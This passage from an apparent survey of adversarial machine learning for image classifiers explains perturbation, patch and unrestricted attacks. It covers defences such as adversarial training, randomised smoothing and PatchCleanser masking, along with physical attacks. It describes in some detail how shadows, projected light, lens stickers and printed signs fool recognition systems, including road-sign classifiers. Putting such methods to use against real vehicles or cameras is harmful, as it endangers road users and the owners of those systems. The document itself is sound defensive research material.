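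By contrast, the older paper *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that its printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. This is compatible with Wang's results, which also include a car that two attacks fooled every time. Together, the two studies show that an attack's success on one car is weak evidence that it will work on another.

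### What "more practical" means

A patch attacker needs a printer and brief access to the object, but not to the camera or its software. An attacker who wants to add faint noise to the camera's entire view has no comparable way to do it with paper and glue. Patches are therefore more practical, mainly because they are easy to put in place. However, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, the patches of Bai and colleagues and of Yuan and Zhang failed roughly half the time, mostly from within a few metres.

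A rate like that may be enough for some attackers. A person who wants a phone app to mislabel a product can move the phone until the app gets it wrong. But someone who wants passing cars to miss a stop sign can't choose the distance, the angle or the model of car, and may have to succeed in every frame.

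## Which defences each limit makes possible

The limit on an attacker defines which images a defender needs to prepare for. If a program can search the allowed images for ones that fool the classifier, the defender can train the classifier on them. If the set of allowed images is simple enough, the defender may be able to prove that none of them changes the label. Both defences are possible against perturbations limited to a norm ball and patches limited to a small region. Unrestricted attacks can use any believable image, and that set is too vague for a program to search fully or for a proof to cover.

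### Training against small perturbations

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average loss on the worst allowed version of each one:

$$\min_{\theta} \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x + \delta), y) \Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the defender's. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, call the exact problem highly intractable. In practice, defenders follow Mądry and colleagues and use PGD to approximate the maximum:

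1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Run PGD on each one to find a version within the budget that has a high loss.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on these altered images, using the original labels.
4. Repeat with the new parameters, because the old attacks may no longer work.

Adversarial training with ten PGD steps needs 11 forward and backward passes through the network for each weight update instead of one, so training takes roughly 11 times as long. The trained classifier runs at its normal speed.

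The third step reuses the original label, which is safe only if the budget is too small to change what people see. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) double the training budget on CIFAR-10 from 8/255 to 16/255. In one example, an altered frog looks partly like a deer, but the network must still learn to call it a frog. Their results include standard PGD training and TRADES, a variant that trains the network to give similar outputs for the clean and altered images. The last two columns give accuracy under two strong attacks, AutoAttack and GAMA.

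| Method | Training budget | Clean images | AutoAttack, 8/255 | GAMA, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 8/255 | 81.12% | 48.58% | 15.77% |
| PGD training | 16/255 | 64.93% | 46.21% | 26.73% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53% | 49.42% | 19.27% |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30% | 35.12% | 10.10% |

With the larger budget, PGD training improved accuracy against the larger attack by 11 points but reduced accuracy on clean images by 16 points. TRADES did worse on all three measures, including accuracy under attacks of the size used in training.

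Most researchers compare defences on RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests them with a fixed combination of four attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews 186 of the leaderboard's networks. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 labels 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' network labelled 45.8% of images correctly against twenty steps of PGD with the same budget.

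ImageNet is harder, and the usual budget there is only 4/255. The 30 ImageNet networks in Bunzel's review average 73.12% accuracy on clean images and 46.69% under attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* tests many of the same networks on a sample of 1,000 images. In this 2026 comparison, a version of the convolutional network ConvNeXt-S scored 75.0% on clean images and 53.6% under AutoAttack. The comparison leaves out some of the leading networks, so this score isn't the ImageNet record.

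A stronger attack could lower these scores. One Wide ResNet in the comparison scored 48.4% against 100 steps of PGD but 42.4% against AutoAttack.

Adversarial training also makes networks less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compares each network with an undefended one of the same or similar design and finds an average loss of 7.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 leader scores 5.9 points below the best undefended network, which scores 99.5%, so the leader misclassifies about 13 times as many ordinary images.

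### Proving a radius with random noise

Randomised smoothing replaces the search for a worst image with a proof. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing it as a certified defence for the $L_2$ norm. The defender starts with a base classifier $f$, usually trained on noisy images, and runs it on many noisy copies of the picture. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the most common answer:

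$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \ P\big(f(x + \eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The second expression means that every value in the image receives its own random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose the base classifier gives the winning class with a probability $p$ above one half. No change with an $L_2$ size smaller than

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can then alter the smoothed classifier's answer. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. With $\sigma = 0.5$, agreement on 90% of the noisy copies certifies a radius of 0.64, and agreement on 99% certifies 1.16.

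The proof considers the worst base classifier that could have produced the observed $p$. When an attacker moves the image a distance $r$, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The winning class loses the most probability if a flat boundary, at right angles to the movement, separates it from the other classes. In that case its probability falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which reaches one half exactly when $r = R$. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it applies to any architecture.

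A defender can only estimate $p$ from a sample, so the certificate holds with high confidence instead of certainty. Wu and colleagues ran the network on 1,000 noisy copies of each picture. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that $p$ is at least 0.993. That caps the radius at about $2.46\sigma$. More noise raises the cap but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

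A radius of 0.64 is larger than the average change of 0.32 that Carlini and Wagner needed to fool an undefended Inception v3, but it is small compared with a typical $L_\infty$ budget. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour photograph by just one 8-bit level produces an $L_2$ change of about 1.5.

### Masking a patch without knowing where it is

A patch attacker can change pixels by any amount, so a defender has to make use of the patch's small area instead. Covering the patch with a blank mask would remove the attack. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, however, and can't tell which masked copy of the picture to trust. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, solve this with two rounds of masking:

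1. Place each mask from a fixed set on the picture, one at a time, and classify every masked copy.
2. If all the copies get the same label, return it and stop.
3. Otherwise, find the most common label and set aside the copies that got any other label.
4. Take one of these minority copies, add every mask in the set to it as a second mask, and classify the results. If they all get the minority copy's label, return that label and stop.
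5. If they disagree, reject that copy and try the next. If every minority copy fails, return the most common label from the first round.

Suppose a patch on a picture of a dog makes the network label it "cat". In the first round, the defence places a mask in a different position on each of several copies of the picture. The network labels the copy with the whole patch hidden "dog", the copy with half of it hidden "fox", and all the others "cat". In the second round, adding another mask to the "dog" copy doesn't change its label, because none of the patch is left. The "fox" copy still contains half the patch, and when a second mask hides that half, the label changes to "dog", which rules out "fox".

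The guarantee rests on two conditions. Wherever the patch is, at least one mask must cover it completely, since a partly covered patch leaves the attacker in control of some pixels. The network must also label the clean picture correctly under every possible pair of masks. If both conditions hold, the algorithm can't return a wrong label at any of its three exits:

- **The first round is unanimous.** One mask hides the whole patch, and that copy gets the correct label by the second condition. If all the copies agree, they must agree on the correct label.
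- **A minority copy passes the second round.** One of the second masks hides the whole patch, so at least one answer is correct. If all the answers agree, they are all correct.
- **No minority copy passes.** If the most common label were wrong, the copy with the patch hidden would be in the minority. It would have passed the second round, because every second mask leaves its label correct. The most common label must therefore be right.

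To prove that the defence will label a picture correctly, the defender needs a clean copy with a known label and must check the network's answer under every pair of masks. Agreement between masked copies of an unfamiliar picture isn't proof, because the network can give the same wrong label to all of them. The certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that pass the check. It is a lower limit on accuracy against any attacker who keeps to the patch size, including one who knows exactly how the defence works.

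### Choosing the masks

A 32-pixel square patch can occupy 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions in a 224-pixel square image. Using a separate mask for each would take far too long, so Xiang and colleagues use fewer, larger masks. For an image $n$ pixels wide, a patch $p$ pixels wide and $k$ masks along each side, their rule is

$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n - p + 1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1,$$

where $s$ is the spacing between the starts of neighbouring masks, $m$ is the width of each mask, and the brackets mean rounding up. With $n = 224$, $p = 32$ and $k = 6$, the spacing is $\lceil 193/6 \rceil = 33$ pixels and the masks are $32 + 33 - 1 = 64$ pixels wide.

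Counting pixels from 0, the masks start at 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The last one moves back slightly so that it ends at the edge of the image. The first mask covers pixels 0 to 63 and hides any patch that starts between 0 and 32. A patch starting at 33 sticks out of the first mask but fits under the second. If the masks were 63 pixels wide, a patch starting at 32 would stick out of both the first and second masks by one pixel.

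Using the same positions vertically gives 36 masks. Each hides 8.2% of the picture, four times the area of the patch. With three positions along each side, each mask would have to be 96 pixels wide and would hide 18% of the picture. The network would have fewer masked copies to classify, but each would be harder to recognise.

### What the masks can certify

With a vision transformer and 36 masks, PatchCleanser certified 66.4% of ImageNet test images against a square patch covering 1% of the image, 62.1% against a 2% patch and 59.0% against a 3% patch. The best earlier defence had certified 26.0% against a 2% patch. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide and to 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the image.

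The defence lowers clean accuracy only slightly. Set up for a 2% patch, it labelled 83.9% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% for the undefended transformer. Its main drawback is computing time. A clean picture usually takes 36 runs of the network, but a picture that produces many minority labels can take more than a thousand. In a test on 5,000 pictures, the most accurate setting took 672 milliseconds per picture and certified 62.2% of them. With fewer masks, the time fell to 79 milliseconds and certified accuracy to 44.3%. Adversarial training, by contrast, lowers accuracy on clean pictures but adds no time once the network is in use.

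The guarantee fails if the patch is larger than the defender assumed. Overestimating the size is much safer, since it barely affects clean accuracy and lowers certified accuracy only gradually. The limit applies to the patch's size in the image, so a sticker that is within it from 10 metres away may exceed it when the camera comes closer.

Allowing more shapes or more patches also lowers certified accuracy. Xiang and colleagues used masks of six shapes to cover every rectangle with up to 1% of the image's area. This certified 49.8% of 500 images, compared with 68.2% for a 1% square alone. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% squares, compared with 63.2% against one 2% square. For two patches, the network has to classify the image correctly under every combination of four masks, and there are 58,905 ways to choose four different masks from 36.

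### Later masking defences

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking with one. It overlaps the masks so that exactly $k$ of them completely cover any possible patch. When the network's predictions on the masked copies disagree, the defence returns the label that appears exactly $k$ times, or the most common label if none does. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of masks instead of its square. Lyu and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 13.4% higher than PatchCleanser's, with clean accuracy nearly the same as an undefended network's.

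Their voting rule, as they describe it, seems to leave a gap. If the $k$ copies without the patch get the correct label and one more copy does too, that label appears $k + 1$ times. The rule then falls back on the most common label, which may be the attacker's. PatchCleanser needs its second round to settle cases like this.

PatchCleanser's certificate requires a clean picture and its true label, but someone running a camera has neither. That person could instead check whether the network's answer on the incoming picture stays the same under every pair of masks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that a patched picture that fools the network always fails this check if the clean original would have passed it. One mask hides the patch and restores the original label, which differs from the network's answer on the unmasked picture.

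MRCert looks for a single mask after which no three further masks can change the label. If it finds one, it can certify the label even if the picture already contains a patch. The proof assumes that every picture is either clean or a clean picture with one patch of limited size. For patches 16 pixels wide, Zhou and colleagues report 35.1% certified accuracy on adversarially patched ImageNet pictures, on which an earlier defence, PatchCURE, failed completely. The figure is lower than PatchCleanser's partly because certifying a picture that may already contain a patch is harder.

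### Why nobody can certify "believable"

A certificate against unrestricted attacks would have to show that $f(x') = y$ for every believable picture $x'$ that people label $y$. Certifying one photograph of a bicycle would therefore mean proving that the classifier recognises every believable picture of a bicycle. Defenders can't check this with a radius or a list of masks, because nobody can define the set of believable bicycle pictures precisely enough for a program.

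One alternative is to approximate human judgement with a perceptual distance. LPIPS, for example, compares the features that a neural network finds in two images. Addepalli and colleagues use it to make training images that fool the classifier but still look like the original to people. Their attack maximises

$$L(f(x'), y) - \lambda \cdot \text{LPIPS}(x, x'),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a visible difference. They alternate these images with strongly altered ones that may look like another class. For the second group, the network learns a blend of its own predictions instead of the original label. On CIFAR-10, the method did better than earlier ones at both 8/255 and 16/255.

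How well a perceptual distance works depends on the network used to compute it. The usual version of LPIPS, based on AlexNet, couldn't distinguish changes that alter the human label from changes that don't, but a version based on an adversarially trained network could. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect perceptual distance would be as hard to find as a perfect classifier. Addepalli and colleagues also kept every change within an $L_\infty$ budget, so their method extends the range of perturbations a network can resist but doesn't cover unrestricted attacks in general.

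Researchers also test defences against kinds of attack the defences weren't designed for. *Auto-ART* describes MultiRobustBench, in which Dai and colleagues tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When they counted the worst result across the attacks, accuracy fell below random guessing. Some fall was inevitable, because an attacker who can choose among so many methods has a much larger constraint set, but the result still shows that a model's score against one attack is a poor guide to its scores against others.

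Purification is meant to clean the picture before it is classified. A common version adds noise, then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and, ideally, the attacker's changes. This suits faint perturbations, which look like noise. It should help less if the attacker has recoloured a wall or generated a new picture with a diffusion model, because the result may already resemble the natural pictures the cleaning model was trained on.

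A detector only has to recognise that an image has been attacked. Kumar and Agarwal trained detectors on clean pictures and pictures with one particular patch. A detector that used features from VGG-16 was right about 99% of the time when tested on the same patch. Features from a vision transformer worked better on patches that were new to the detectors. Detectors trained on known attacks thus have much the same difficulty as classifiers when the attack changes.

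Wu and colleagues point out that even with a perfect detector, the system still has to decide what to do with the picture. Minority Reports, an earlier masking defence, only raises an alarm. Xiang and colleagues found that it could certify 74.3% of ImageNet pictures against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser, but an attacker can set off the alarm every time and prevent the system from giving an answer. That may be acceptable if a person can take over, but not in a driverless car.

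### Protection against the wrong kind of attack

Wu and colleagues tested whether defences built against perturbations also stop attacks confined to part of an object. In the first test, the attacker added adversarial eyeglass frames, covering 6.5% of the pixels, to photographs of ten people. Under strong attacks, the best adversarially trained network correctly identified fewer than 40% of the faces. It had also lost about 20 points of accuracy on clean photographs. With randomised smoothing, accuracy was below 20% even under fairly weak attacks and often close to zero under strong ones.

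In the second test, the attacker added stickers to 40 pictures of stop signs. Under strong attacks, the best adversarially trained network stayed below 50% accuracy, and smoothing reached slightly more than 60%. The same networks were much better at resisting the norm-bounded attacks they had been trained for. Wu and colleagues conclude that the training worked but prepared the networks for the wrong attack.

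The sizes of the changes help explain this. Turning a black 32 × 32 square white has an $L_2$ size of about 55, far beyond the certified radius of 1.16 in the earlier example. A network trained on changes of up to 8 levels has had no direct training on changes of 200 levels.

Wu and colleagues then kept the adversarial training formula but changed the constraint set. Their attacker places a rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the picture and can set the pixels inside it to almost any value. They report that networks trained on these rectangles were highly robust to the physical attacks they studied, which included eyeglass frames and stickers of other shapes. A constraint set can therefore be useful in training without matching the real attack exactly. However, they simulated the frames and stickers on image files, so the results don't account for printing, distance or viewing angle.

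Bai and colleagues tested their inconspicuous patches on defended networks that the attacker didn't know. They made the patches using an ordinary Inception v3, then tried them on two adversarially trained networks. An Inception v3 trained with an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255 mislabelled 60.18% of the patched pictures, and a MobileNetV2 trained with an $L_2$ budget of 3 mislabelled 79.52%. An ordinary MobileNetV2 mislabelled 90.46%, so training against perturbations seems to have helped a little.

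Bai and colleagues again give no accuracy on the clean pictures, so the patches may not have caused all of these errors. The adversarially trained ImageNet networks in Bunzel's review mislabel 27% of clean pictures on average, so ordinary mistakes could account for a good part of the 60.18%. The rate for the defended Inception v3 ranged by class from 23% for desktop computers to 80% for street signs.

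Unrestricted attacks also get around defences against perturbations. Song and colleagues generated digits that fooled two certified classifiers, and the recolouring attack NCF fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

PatchCleanser is weak against faint noise that covers the whole picture, because no mask in its set can hide all of it. If an attacker finds noise that produces the same wrong label under all 36 masks, PatchCleanser returns that label in the first round. PatchCleanser works with any classifier, so a defender could combine it with an adversarially trained network. But on ImageNet, adversarial training would lower clean accuracy by about 8.5 points even before masking, and certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.

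## Attacks that fit two categories or none, and other ways to divide them

Some attacks stay within two of the three limits, and a few stay within none. Patch attacks and physical attacks also overlap only partly, because several physical attacks don't use a patch.

### Between a perturbation and a patch

An $L_0$ attack is a perturbation attack, because a norm sets its limit, but it resembles a patch attack in making large changes to a few pixels. Every image with a patch of $k$ pixels also lies within an $L_0$ budget of $k$:

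$$\{\, m \odot p + (1 - m) \odot x : m \in M_k \,\} \subseteq \{\, x' : \lVert x' - x \rVert_0 \le k \,\}.$$

Here $M_k$ is the set of masks that cover one block of $k$ pixels. With $k = 1$ the two sets are identical, so a one-pixel attack is both the smallest $L_0$ attack and the smallest patch attack. With larger budgets, the $L_0$ attacker can choose from far more masks. A 40 × 40 patch fits into a 299 × 299 photograph in 67,600 positions, while the number of ways to choose 1,600 individual pixels has more than 3,400 digits.

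This freedom seems to let attackers change fewer pixels. Carlini and Wagner changed 410 on average to produce a randomly chosen label on Inception v3, while LaVAN's patches for the same network covered 1,764, though Karmon and colleagues weren't looking for the smallest patch that works. Scattered pixels also get around PatchCleanser, because no single mask covers them all. But they lack the patch's main practical advantage, since an attacker can't print them as one small sticker.

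A semi-transparent watermark connects the two kinds in a different way. If the mark $w$ has opacity $\alpha$, each pixel value under it becomes

$$x' = (1 - \alpha)\,x + \alpha\, w.$$

At opacity $\alpha = 1$, the mark replaces what was there, as a patch does. At lower opacities, it changes each pixel value by at most $\alpha$, so a mark at 8/255, about 3%, stays within the usual $L_\infty$ limit even if it covers the whole picture. At 30%, it can change a value by about 76 levels out of 255, and a mark that strong across the whole picture breaks both the usual norm limit and the limit on area. It could still count as an unrestricted attack, since people can see what is behind it and are used to watermarks on photographs.

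### Natural-looking patches and noisy generated images

Bai and colleagues make their patches with a chain of generators, a technique more typical of unrestricted attacks. Theirs is still a patch attack because it changes only a small region of the image. PatchCleanser's guarantee applies equally to these patches and to conspicuous ones, since the proof depends on a patch's size, not its appearance. Many of the images are probably also unrestricted adversarial images, because people usually failed to notice the patch.

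The second attack by Song and colleagues adds a small trainable pattern to a generated picture. A norm limit restricts how far the result can be from that generated picture, but not how far it can be from any image in the dataset.

The added pattern made little difference against the networks under direct attack. With a pattern of up to 0.3, the success rate against the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues went from 85.2% to 85.0%. With patterns of up to 0.03, it rose from 84.2% to 91.6% for house numbers and fell from 91.1% to 86.7% for portraits. Most of the attack's success came from the generator, although the pattern helped the digits fool other networks too.

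### Changes that break all three limits

Gilmer and colleagues devised an attack on images of handwritten digits that can change any pixel by any amount, except the digit's bright pixels and a two-pixel border around them. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which resists most changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, resisted none of these attacks. The changes were large under every norm and covered most of the picture. People can still read the digit, but few would mistake the result for an ordinary scan of handwriting.

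In a simpler version, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle. This required no knowledge of the network, and half of the attacks caused a mistake within six queries. Gilmer and colleagues describe the adversarial patch as similar in spirit to these attacks, because it also preserves the content without hiding the change.

Fooling images fit none of the three kinds. They look like noise or abstract designs to people, but a classifier confidently assigns them to a known class. Song and colleagues distinguish them from unrestricted adversarial images because fooling images don't usually look legitimate to people. They have no correct human label to preserve, so they aren't adversarial images in the sense used here.

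### How the three sets overlap

The three kinds overlap. Under Song and colleagues' definitions, perturbation-based adversarial images also count as unrestricted, but only because the definitions require that people find the perturbed image believable and give it the original label. Keeping a change inside a norm ball doesn't guarantee either condition, and people no longer give the original label to the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered.

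How much patch attacks overlap with perturbation attacks depends on the norm. Patch attacks lie inside an $L_0$ ball, as shown above, but only some lie inside an $L_\infty$ ball of radius 8/255. A faint change confined to a small square is both a patch and an $L_\infty$ perturbation, while a high-contrast sticker is only a patch.

Whether a patched image is also unrestricted depends on whether it can look realistic to people, as Song and colleagues require, despite an obvious sticker. A photograph of a banana with a printed patch lying beside it should qualify, because it is an unaltered photograph of real objects. The same patch pasted into an image file at an odd angle, with nothing to hold it up, might not qualify. Song and colleagues let their workers reject a picture as illegitimate, but they didn't show them patches.

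Unlike Song's definition, *SCOOTER*'s excludes images made from scratch and unaltered photographs that the classifier gets wrong, because it requires a reference photograph that the classifier labels correctly. *SCOOTER*'s definition also covers only changes that no pixel norm characterises, so a strict reading would exclude patches, which obey an $L_0$ limit. It does include attacks that put a norm limit on a generative model's internal code, because the pixels can still change by any amount.

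### The 3D-printed turtle

The best-known physical attack without a patch makes a classifier mistake a toy turtle for a rifle. Athalye and colleagues kept the turtle's shape and changed only its surface colours. They optimised the colours with EOT, which averaged over simulated views of the turtle from every side, and penalised visible colour differences. They picked the target label, "rifle", at random.

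They also had to allow for the printing process, because colours varied noticeably from one 3D print to the next. Eykholt and colleagues penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce, but Athalye and colleagues treated colour errors as another random transformation. During the search, they multiplied each colour channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and shifted it by up to 0.15 in either direction. They also varied the lighting and added camera noise.

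They then photographed the printed turtle 100 times while walking around it, and did the same with a baseball whose target label was "espresso". The victim model was Inception v3.

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Prints with ordinary colours always received the correct label, so the altered surface caused the errors. Many of the other wrong labels were close to the target. After "rifle", the turtle's most common label was "revolver", followed by "holster". The test covered only two objects, and the search simulated views from only a narrow range of camera distances.

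The turtle is closest to a perturbation attack, with a penalty on the size of the change instead of a fixed limit. But Athalye and colleagues say that the changes are noticeable in some of their examples, and in simulation, 3D objects needed an average colour change per pixel about 100 times larger than flat pictures did. The attacker must know the classifier's internals and control how the whole object is made.

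Attackers could make a whole road sign in the same way. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) describes one such attack with a reported success rate of 95.74%, but calls using a whole adversarial sign impractical in the real world. That seems too strong, because *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* extended the same attack to make changes to speed-limit signs less noticeable, and its printed signs fooled a commercial car on the road. Putting up a sign would take an attacker more time and equipment than attaching a sticker, but could be done without touching the car.

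### A translucent sticker on the camera lens

An attacker who can reach the camera doesn't need to alter any object. *Adversarial camera stickers* describes a clear sticker printed with a few small dots. On the lens, each dot is too close to be in focus, so it appears in the picture as a soft, translucent spot. The watermark formula describes this well if the opacity fades with distance from the centre of the spot:

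$$\alpha(i,j) = \alpha_{\max} \exp\!\big(-d(i,j)^{\beta}\big), \qquad d(i,j) = \frac{(i - i_c)^2 + (j - j_c)^2}{r^2}.$$

The spot's centre is $(i_c, j_c)$, its radius is $r$, and $\beta$ sets how sharp its edge is. Below a certain size, shrinking the printed dot makes the spot fainter but no smaller. The attacker therefore can't put fine noise on a lens, which rules out most of the patterns that perturbation attacks use.

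Li, Schmidt and Kolter first worked out what kinds of spot they could make by photographing a scene with and without each of 50 printed dots and fitting the formula to the results. They then built the attack one dot at a time, trying 10 colours at each of 45 × 45 positions, or 20,250 options per dot. Finally, they fine-tuned the positions using the classifier's gradient.

Each physical sticker had six dots and was meant to make ResNet-50 mistake objects of one class for another. In five videos of 1,000 frames each, the classifier gave the target label in 52.5% of frames and the correct label in 26.7%. For example, it called a keyboard a mouse in 548 of 1,000 frames. The drop in accuracy partly reflects ordinary mistakes, since the same network mislabelled 36% of ImageNet's street signs without an attack. The target labels are better evidence of the sticker's effect, because the network almost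 never gave them to the keyboards and street signs without it.

The spots cover more of the picture than a typical patch and can exceed the usual $L_\infty$ budget. In one illustration their maximum opacity is 0.3, the same as the strong watermark above. Li and colleagues argue that people would take the spots for dust, but they did not test this. Their attacker needs physical access to the camera and access to the classifier's internals, but one sticker works on every object of the chosen class that the camera sees.

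### Shadows

In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) alter a road sign without touching it by casting a triangular shadow on it. They model the shadow by converting the picture to a format that separates lightness from colour, then multiplying the lightness inside the triangle by a factor $k$. In a collection of real shadows, the average $k$ was 0.43, so a typical shadow removes more than half of the lightness.

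The search involves only six numbers, the coordinates of the triangle's corners. It starts with a group of random triangles and measures the classifier's confidence in the correct label for each one. Each triangle then moves towards the best position it has found so far and the best one found by the group. The attacker needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its gradient.

With $k = 0.43$, simulated shadows fooled a classifier for American signs 98.23% of the time and one for German signs 90.47% of the time. Successful attacks took an average of about 91 and 127 queries, respectively. Weaker shadows, with $k = 0.70$, fooled the two classifiers 72.71% and 66.73% of the time.

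Outdoors, the researchers used a piece of cardboard to cast a shadow on a 25 mph speed-limit sign, then filmed 220 frames while moving towards it. The classifier misclassified every frame and labelled 95.91% of them as 35 mph. The researchers drew a box around the sign by hand in each frame, so the test doesn't show whether a car's detector would still find it. The outdoor result also comes from a single sign.

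The attacker has to place something between the sign and one strong source of light, and can't choose which wrong label results. The shadow also shifts as the sun moves, which Zhong and colleagues suggest using to schedule an attack for a particular time, such as the morning rush hour. In their simulations, a fixed piece of cardboard fooled the classifier for anywhere from dozens of seconds to several minutes.

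A shadow usually changes the image more than a small norm budget allows, and it can cover much of the sign. It fits the unrestricted kind best, if people find it natural. Zhong and colleagues say people do, but offer no human study to support this.

The restricted shape of the shadows helps defenders. Training with random shadows cut the attack's success rate from about 98% to 59% on the American signs and from about 90% to 74% on the German ones, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (2022) proposes another defence that gives the classifier an extra map of each sign. The map marks pixels as light or dark by a threshold that adapts to their surroundings, so an even shadow should change the map mostly at the shadow's edges.

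### Projected light

Unlike a shadow, a projector can only add light. *SLAP* (2020) tests this kind of attack with an office projector costing about \$1,500, placed 2 metres from a real stop sign. At full zoom, it put roughly 800 lux of white light on the sign. The researchers varied the surrounding light from 120 to 600 lux and could produce fewer colours in brighter surroundings, because the projected light made up less of the sign's appearance. Direct sunlight is often tens of thousands of lux, so the attacker needs some control over when the car arrives, as well as control over a nearby projector.

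An attacker can also use a projector to carry out a perturbation attack on a real object. According to *Adversarial Color Projection* (2022), a method called OPAD takes a subtle digital perturbation, amplifies it and projects it onto the target. The amplification makes the pattern strong enough for the camera to record, but also easier to see.

An attacker who uses light leaves nothing on the sign and can turn the light off, but the equipment may reveal them. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) argues that people can easily trace visible beams to their source. A laser is also harder to aim because, according to *Adversarial Color Projection*, small displacements can spoil the attack.

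### Sorting physical attacks by what the attacker touches

Physical attackers can change a surface, the light or the camera, so some surveys sort attacks by the material used. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) has separate groups for stickers and for manipulated light. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) groups stickers on lenses with stickers on objects, but also describes projector attacks and attacks that exploit the camera. In one camera attack, the same change fooled a classifier when one camera's software processed the picture, but not when other cameras' software did.

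*The Fluorescent Veil* sorts attacks by target instead, separating those on cameras from those on traffic signs. This is more useful to someone defending a car, who can inspect its camera but not every sign on the road. It is less informative about what a classifier has to withstand, because attacks on signs include both small stickers and full-size printed signs.

These schemes classify attacks by how the attacker makes a change, so they don't replace the three constraint sets, which define the images that can result. A projector, for instance, could produce either a faint pattern across a sign or a bright spot in one corner.

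### Sorting attacks by what people must accept

Gilmer and colleagues proposed another classification, based on whether a real attacker must start from a given input and what a person must think of the result.

| Kind of input | Starting point | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given | People can't tell it from the original | No convincing case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given | It still shows the same particular thing | Pirated boxing match |
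| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | It looks like a real input | Disguise worn past security guards |
| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries the required content | Advertisement in a spam image |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | None | Unlocking a stolen phone |

The second and fourth kinds are easy to confuse. In the second, someone posting an embarrassing picture of a particular person has to keep that person recognisable. In the fourth, a spammer only has to get the advertisement across and can design a new image from scratch.

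Perturbation attacks are closest to the first kind, indistinguishable perturbations, but Gilmer and colleagues say the fit is poor because norms are a bad guide to what people notice. Patch attacks on a given photograph fit the second kind, content-preserving perturbations, if the main object stays recognisable. A patch that blends in comes closer to the first kind.

Unrestricted attacks fall under several of these kinds. An edited photograph keeps the original's content. Song's generated digits have no given original and must both look real and show the intended digit, so they combine the third and fourth requirements. Fooling images fit the last kind, since people don't have to see anything in them.

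### Whether attackers need to hide

The first row of the table has no example because Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make the altered image indistinguishable from the original, and couldn't find one. They found well over fifty papers on defences, many claiming to improve security, that used much the same rules, where the attacker is given a random image and may change it only within a small norm bound.

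Gilmer and colleagues question the usual justification for studying these attacks, an attack on a stop sign, because anyone who wants cars to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Both methods work from every angle and in any light, and neither requires knowledge of machine learning. Cars must cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind sometimes blows signs over. In face recognition, an attacker who must also get past a guard would do better with a convincing disguise than with patterned glasses that fool only the software.

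An attacker may not need to change the image. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images and hopes the classifier gets one wrong. Defences that make more mistakes on ordinary images, as adversarially trained networks usually do, are more vulnerable to this attack.

These arguments count against claims about security more than against the study of small perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues accept that attackers often benefit from being less noticeable, for example because the attack lasts longer before someone discovers it. The dots on the lens sticker don't have to be invisible, but the attack ends once the camera's owner notices them and cleans the lens.

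Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper and helped introduce FGSM, gives the best reply. He argues that the number of possible errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. Images made with FGSM are a tiny fraction of all possible images, but nearly all of them fool an undefended network. An attacker can produce them on demand and use them against several models, whereas ordinary mistakes are harder to predict. He also defends work on small perturbations as basic research that may help with security later.

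Goodfellow's answer to the test set attack is that defenders should estimate how often they will face an attacker. Suppose a defence costs $c$ points of accuracy on clean images and gains $g$ points under attack. If every mistake is equally harmful, the defence reduces the total number of mistakes when the share of inputs that come from attackers is greater than

$$\frac{c}{c + g}.$$

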